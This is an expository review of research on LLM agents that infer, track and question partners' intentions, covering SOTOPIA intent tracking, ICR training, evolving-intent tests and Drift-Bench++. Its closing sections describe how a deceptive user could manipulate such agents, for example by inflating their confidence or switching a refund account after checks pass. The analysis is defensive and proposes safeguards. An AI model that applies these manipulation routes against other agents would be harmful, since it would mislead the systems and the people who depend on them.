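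*Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Xia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that, unlike dialogue critic-guided sampling, assigns explicit probabilities to its partner's possible intentions. Before the conversation, a language model reads the scenario, lists three to five intentions the partner might have and gives each a probability. After each utterance from the partner, the model estimates how likely a person with each intention would be to say it. The agent then updates its belief $B_t$ by Bayes' rule, multiplying each intention's probability by this estimate and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

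In an invented example, an agent selling a bicycle assigns a probability of 0.5 to the buyer wanting the lowest price, 0.3 to wanting to finish quickly and 0.2 to wanting to stay on good terms. The buyer writes, "I have to leave in ten minutes." If the model judges this message three times as likely from a buyer who wants to finish quickly as from either of the others, the probabilities become 0.31, 0.56 and 0.13.

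The agent also calculates how confident it is:

$$C_t = 1 - \frac{H(B_t)}{\log |\Theta|}.$$

The entropy $H$ measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, and $|\Theta|$ is the number of intentions on the list. Confidence is 0 when all the intentions are equally likely and 1 when the agent is certain. The prompt tells the agent to ask questions to get more information when confidence is low, and when it is high, the agent pursues its own goal, assuming the most likely intention is right. The buyer's message raises confidence only from 0.06 to 0.14, so the agent still has good reason to ask.

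### Doing better than an agent that knows the truth

Xia and colleagues tested the agent in SOTOPIA, a collection of role-played social situations in which two agents with private goals talk to each other. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B wrote the agent's replies. GPT-4o played the partner and rated the results on seven scales, including goal achievement, relationship, knowledge gained and respect for social norms. According to the paper, tracking intentions raised the agent's overall score by 9.0% across all 90 scenarios and by 4.1% on the 14 hardest. The agent also outscored a version of the same model that was given the partner's true intention at every turn, by 0.6% across all scenarios and by 1.7% on the hardest.

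| Agent | Goal, all scenarios | Overall, all scenarios | Goal, hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.71 | 3.13 | 5.90 |
| With intention tracking | 7.32 | 3.45 | 5.93 |
| Told the true intention | 7.62 | 3.38 | 6.14 |

These percentages don't match the printed scores, which work out to a gain of 10.2% over the baseline on the full set and leads of 2.1% and 3.6% over the informed agent.

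Xia and colleagues suggest that the informed agent follows a fixed course, while uncertainty encourages the tracking agent to explore. Uncertainty can't be an advantage in general, because an agent that knows the truth can always act as if it didn't. An agent that used its knowledge well would therefore score at least as high. In the table, the informed agent did better at achieving its goal, and the tracking agent made up for this on the other six scales. One of those scales rewards gaining knowledge, which an agent that asks more questions will tend to do.

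Another, simpler explanation is that the small model gets a much stronger model's reading of the conversation at every turn, because GPT-4o produces the list of intentions and all the probability estimates. The informed agent gets only the partner's goal. A fairer comparison would give both agents the same commentary from GPT-4o and tell only one of them the partner's true intention.

A deceptive partner could exploit the confidence measure, because it reflects how concentrated the agent's belief is, not whether it is correct. If a buyer wants the lowest price but sends three messages that suggest a hurry, the probability of a hurry rises from 0.30 to 0.92 and confidence reaches 0.70. The agent then has less reason to ask questions, although its belief has moved further from the truth. To resist this, the list of possible intents would have to include "wants a low price and is pretending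 to be in a hurry", and the model would have to recognise that such a buyer says the same things as one who is in a hurry.

### A colleague's bad suggestion

An honest partner can also give bad advice. Suppose four cards show U, S, 8 and 9, and a group has to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only U and 9 can break the rule, U if it has an odd number on the back and 9 if it has a vowel.

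*Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) illustrates its aim with a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. An agent plans to turn over only U, and its partner suggests turning over 8 as well, to see whether it has a vowel. The suggestion is useless because the rule allows any letter behind an even number. An agent that defers to its partner will turn over U and 8, while one that ignores its partner will turn over only U. Both choices are wrong, because the agent also needs to turn over 9, which it has to work out from the rule.

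The agent can't see whether a suggestion is helpful, mistaken or manipulative. Nath and Krishnaswamy model its position as a modified-action Markov decision process, which differs from an ordinary one in that something can change the agent's chosen action before it takes effect. Here the partner's suggestion changes the action, turning a plan to check one set of cards into a decision to check another.

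Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, apply the same model to an agent that makes the suggestions. Its partners may resist or reinterpret what it says before they act. The probability that action $a$ takes effect is then

$$P_A(a \mid s, \pi^I) = \sum_{a'} \pi^I(a' \mid s)\; \pi^C(a \mid s, a'),$$

where $\pi^I(a' \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent suggests $a'$, and $\pi^C(a \mid s, a')$ is the probability that its partners turn this into $a$.

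Suppose one suggestion is worth 10 if the group follows it exactly, but half the time the group garbles it and the result is worth 0. Another is worth 8, and the group always follows it correctly. An agent that judges suggestions by their worth when followed exactly will choose the first and average 5, when it could have had 8.

### Why standard training falls short

Many developers train language models by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses a judge's choice of the better reply in each pair. Both papers prove that the resulting policy is optimal for the ordinary decision process but generally not for the modified one. This makes sense because the judge compares two suggestions without seeing what a group would do with them.

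The 2025 paper extends the claim to standard reinforcement learning, but the claim is less convincing there because the theorem excludes cases where the reward already captures the partner's influence. An agent that practises with a fixed partner and is rewarded for the final result can treat each suggestion as part of the conversation so far. The task is then an ordinary decision process again, and the agent can in principle learn which suggestions to follow. For that kind of training, only the experiments support the need for a new method.

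### Training the agent to reach its own conclusion

The method in the 2025 paper, Interruptible Collaborative Roleplayer (ICR), compares the agent's behaviour in two versions of the same conversation. One is the real conversation. The other adds a notice that the partner's suggestion will definitely not improve the agent's performance, and that it should rely on its own assessment. The training objective is

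$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t U_{\text{task}}\Big] - \lambda_H D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_C \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_{\text{Intent}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_C \,\|\, \pi_C^{\text{CF}}).$$

The first term rewards success at the task. The second keeps the agent's policy $\pi_C$ close to a reference model that imitates good collaborators. The last penalises the agent for behaving differently from $\pi_C^{\text{CF}}$, its own policy when the notice is present. To calculate this penalty, the method computes how likely each token of the agent's reply in the real conversation would have been with the notice, which requires only one additional pass through the model.

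Suppose that after the bad suggestion, the agent turns over U and 8 with probability 0.7 and U and 9 with probability 0.3, and the notice changes these probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is $0.7 \ln(0.7/0.2) + 0.3 \ln(0.3/0.8) = 0.58$. An agent would incur no penalty if it chose U and 9 with probability 0.8 in both versions, or if it wrongly chose U and 8 with probability 0.7 in both. The penalty discourages the agent from agreeing merely because a partner said so, but the agent has to learn the right answer from the task reward.

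Nath and Krishnaswamy also prove a bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,(\epsilon_{\text{task}} + C\,\Delta_{\text{CF}}),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\epsilon_{\text{task}}$ is the error in learning the task, $\Delta_{\text{CF}}$ is the average divergence between the two versions and $C$ is a constant. They point out that a stronger penalty drives $\Delta_{\text{CF}}$ towards zero. But it can also raise $\epsilon_{\text{task}}$, because an agent that stops listening loses the good suggestions too. In their own tests on the card task, a penalty weight of 0.2 worked best, 0.01 was too weak, and 1.0 made the agent put consistency ahead of solving the problem. The bound is also loose. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards that are never negative, it is informative only if the sum in brackets is below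 1/18.

### Results in two group tasks

The researchers trained several Llama-3-8B models to solve the card puzzle and a second task, in which a group uses a balance scale to work out the weights of coloured blocks. Each model took part in 100 conversations per task, with GPT-4o making suggestions for 15 turns. The score for the weights task is the number of statements the group agreed on, multiplied by the share that were correct. The structured version of each task replaces free conversation with a fixed set of moves.

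| Training method | Weights, conversation | Weights, structured | Card accuracy, conversation | Card accuracy, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of GPT-4o | 5.97 | 6.04 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| DPO | 9.56 | 7.60 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 7.37 | 7.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| ICR | 14.06 | 10.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

In conversation, ICR beats DPO by 47% on the weights task. Its lead on the card task is smaller, at 0.06, with a margin of 0.02 on each figure. ICR also scores higher on "common ground gain", another measure for the card task, with 3.35 against 2.94 for standard reinforcement learning. This measure counts how many new kinds of solution came up during the conversation, so it reflects the variety of ideas more than agreement.

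These results show that ICR groups finish with better answers. They are weaker evidence that the agent can tell good suggestions from bad ones, because they don't show its responses to each kind separately. GPT-4o was trying to help, so any bad suggestions it made were mistakes. The training data also came from conversations it had produced, so the agents were already familiar with its style. Nath and Krishnaswamy leave adversarial partners, human partners and games of deception such as Diplomacy to future work.

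The 2026 study trained agents to make suggestions using six methods and tested each method under two conditions. In one, the GPT-4o collaborators could choose to alter a suggestion. In the other, a prompt required them to alter every one. On the weights task, forced alteration raised the accuracy-adjusted score for four of the six methods. The score rose most, from 4.6 to 7.8, for FAAF, a method designed for suggestions that make a group stop and reconsider. On the card task, the finer-grained measure of accuracy fell for all six methods, by between 0.003 and 0.104.

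Altered suggestions are therefore not always worse. Collaborators who argue with a suggestion may think harder about the problem, and Nath and colleagues conclude that such friction can deepen agreement. FAAF clearly performs well under this friction, but it differs from the other methods in more than one way, so the comparison doesn't show that it performs well because it allows for altered actions. None of the collaborators was trying to sabotage the group.

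### Users who change their minds

The goal in these group tasks stays the same, but real users often reveal or revise what they want as they go. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) studies the effect by turning single questions with known answers into conversations. The user may reveal details gradually, correct an earlier detail, or finish one task and switch to a related one. By the end of each conversation, the user wants exactly what the original question asked, so the original answer key still applies. The table shows GPT-5.5's accuracy in percent when each kind of change occurs twice in a conversation.

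| | Mathematics | Database queries | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Details revealed gradually | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Details corrected | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Task switched | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All three kinds of change | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

The losses are striking because these users openly announce each change and, by the last turn, have given the agent all the information it needs. Task switching was the hardest change in mathematics and database queries. In web search, however, GPT-5.5 lost far more when details arrived gradually, so task switching was not consistently the hardest change, as Tack and colleagues claim it was. The software figures come from only 50 problems, so a difference of 4 points is two problems.

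Three other models, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3, fell from 56–84% to zero on software repair. Tack and colleagues explain that several agents used all 100 tool calls allowed per turn, mostly to search through code. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 were allowed 200, so the zeros are better evidence of wasted effort than of misread intent.

As a remedy, the experimenters added to every turn a recap of everything the user currently wanted. On database queries with task switches, this raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 65 to 75%, compared with 80% when the whole request came in a single message. Outdated requests still in the conversation can apparently distract even an agent that knows the current intent. The experimenters wrote the recaps from the true intent, whereas a real agent would have to write its own and could get the intent wrong.

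### What clarifying questions recover

The users in that study follow a script, so asking them questions would achieve little. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Drift-Bench++, a benchmark that lets agents ask questions as they shop online or handle retail and airline requests. Tasks begin with a faulty request. In one example, a customer wants black jeans for less than 20 dollars but writes only "options that fit my budget". Fourteen products meet the real requirements, while 25 meet the stated ones. Other faults include false assumptions, wrong details and ambiguous wording.

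The simulated customer may also change their mind without saying so, sometimes because the agent's question made them reconsider. The standard customer starts with 10 patience points and loses 2 for each question and 4 for each rejected proposal, so five questions use up all 10.

The table compares an agent that never asks questions with one that asks free-form questions whenever the request seems unclear. Both use the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The scores are out of 100.

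| Condition | Agent | Online shop | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fault, goals may change | Never asks | 52.5 | 49.9 | 46.6 |
| | Asks | 54.8 | 67.6 | 55.3 |
| Four faults, goals may change | Never asks | 36.7 | 47.4 | 6.8 |
| | Asks | 50.4 | 70.4 | 46.5 |
| One fault, goals fixed | Never asks | 61.6 | 73.4 | 56.9 |
| | Asks | 62.5 | 86.9 | 62.5 |

Asking questions helps most when faults combine. With four faults in an airline request, an agent that never asks nearly always fails, and asking recovers about 40 points, compared with 9 when there is only one fault. Questions compensate less well for changing goals. In retail, an agent that asks scores 67.6 when goals may change, while an agent that never asks scores 73.4 when goals are fixed. In 72% of the asking agent's retail failures after a change of goal, its actions would have satisfied the customer's earlier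 goal, so it had understood that goal but missed the change.

The quality of the questions matters too. In the online shop, 69% of GPT-5.5's questions were about something the customer hadn't yet revealed, nearly twice DeepSeek's share. Yet GPT-5.5 uncovered all the hidden requirements in only 20% of cases, compared with DeepSeek's 34%. In the best overall strategy, the model kept a list of the customer's current requirements, checked each proposal against it and wrote down lessons for later conversations. This strategy scored 58.0, 71.4 and 59.5 in the three settings with one fault, about 3 to 4 points higher than simply asking.

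Zhang and colleagues also looked for these problems in 16,596 sessions from a commercial agent platform. In 23.7% of the sessions on which their judges strictly agreed, the user's request and intent differed in some way. Those sessions took more tool calls and received lower ratings. The company hasn't released the data or named the platform, so outsiders can't check the figure.

### The same remedies with a deceiver

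The gains from asking questions in Drift-Bench++ depend on the customer's honesty. When the simulated customer is evasive, refusing half of all reasonable questions and having less patience, the asking agent's retail score drops from 67.6 to 41.3. Even this customer never lies, though, and gives in if the agent asks for the same detail twice in a row. A deceiver would answer readily but falsely, so more questions would give the agent a more detailed and convincing false story. Questions remain useful if the agent can check the answers elsewhere, for example by comparing a claimed booking with the airline's records.

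Keeping a list of requirements has a similar weakness. The strategy in Drift-Bench++ checks whether a proposal matches what the customer has said or what the agent has found out with its tools. If an item on the list is a lie, a proposal that fits the lie passes the check. Recaps could make this worse by repeating an unproven claim at every turn until it reads like an established fact. If the list recorded where each item came from, the agent could rely on a customer's claim when choosing a pair of jeans but require proof before moving money.

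When an honest user changes their mind, the agent must drop the old goal quickly. A deceiver can exploit this by making an acceptable request, passing the checks and then changing one detail, such as the account that should receive a refund. The strategy in Drift-Bench++ keeps a separate record of requirements that the user has replaced, so an agent could see what had changed and repeat the checks that depended on it. This would delay honest users somewhat, but the agent wouldn't have to decide whether a user was honest.

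ICR's training should carry over best to a deceptive partner, as long as the agent can judge a suggestion for itself. The suggestion to turn over the 8 is equally useless from a confused partner and a malicious one. The method is less suitable when the partner knows something the agent can't check. Suppose the agent's own judgement on a yes-or-no question is right 70% of the time, an honest partner's report is right 90% of the time and a deceiver's is right 10% of the time. If the partner is honest with probability $h$, following the report gives the right answer with probability

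$$0.9h + 0.1(1-h) = 0.1 + 0.8h,$$

which is better than 0.7 only if $h$ is above 0.75. An agent that always relies on itself gives up 20 percentage points of accuracy with honest partners and gains 60 with deceivers. ICR's penalty has the same strength whoever the partner is, so it discourages deference to a colleague with a long record of accurate reports as much as to a stranger. That would be a waste with an honest colleague, although the enemy in Sobel's model also builds up such a record before exploiting it.
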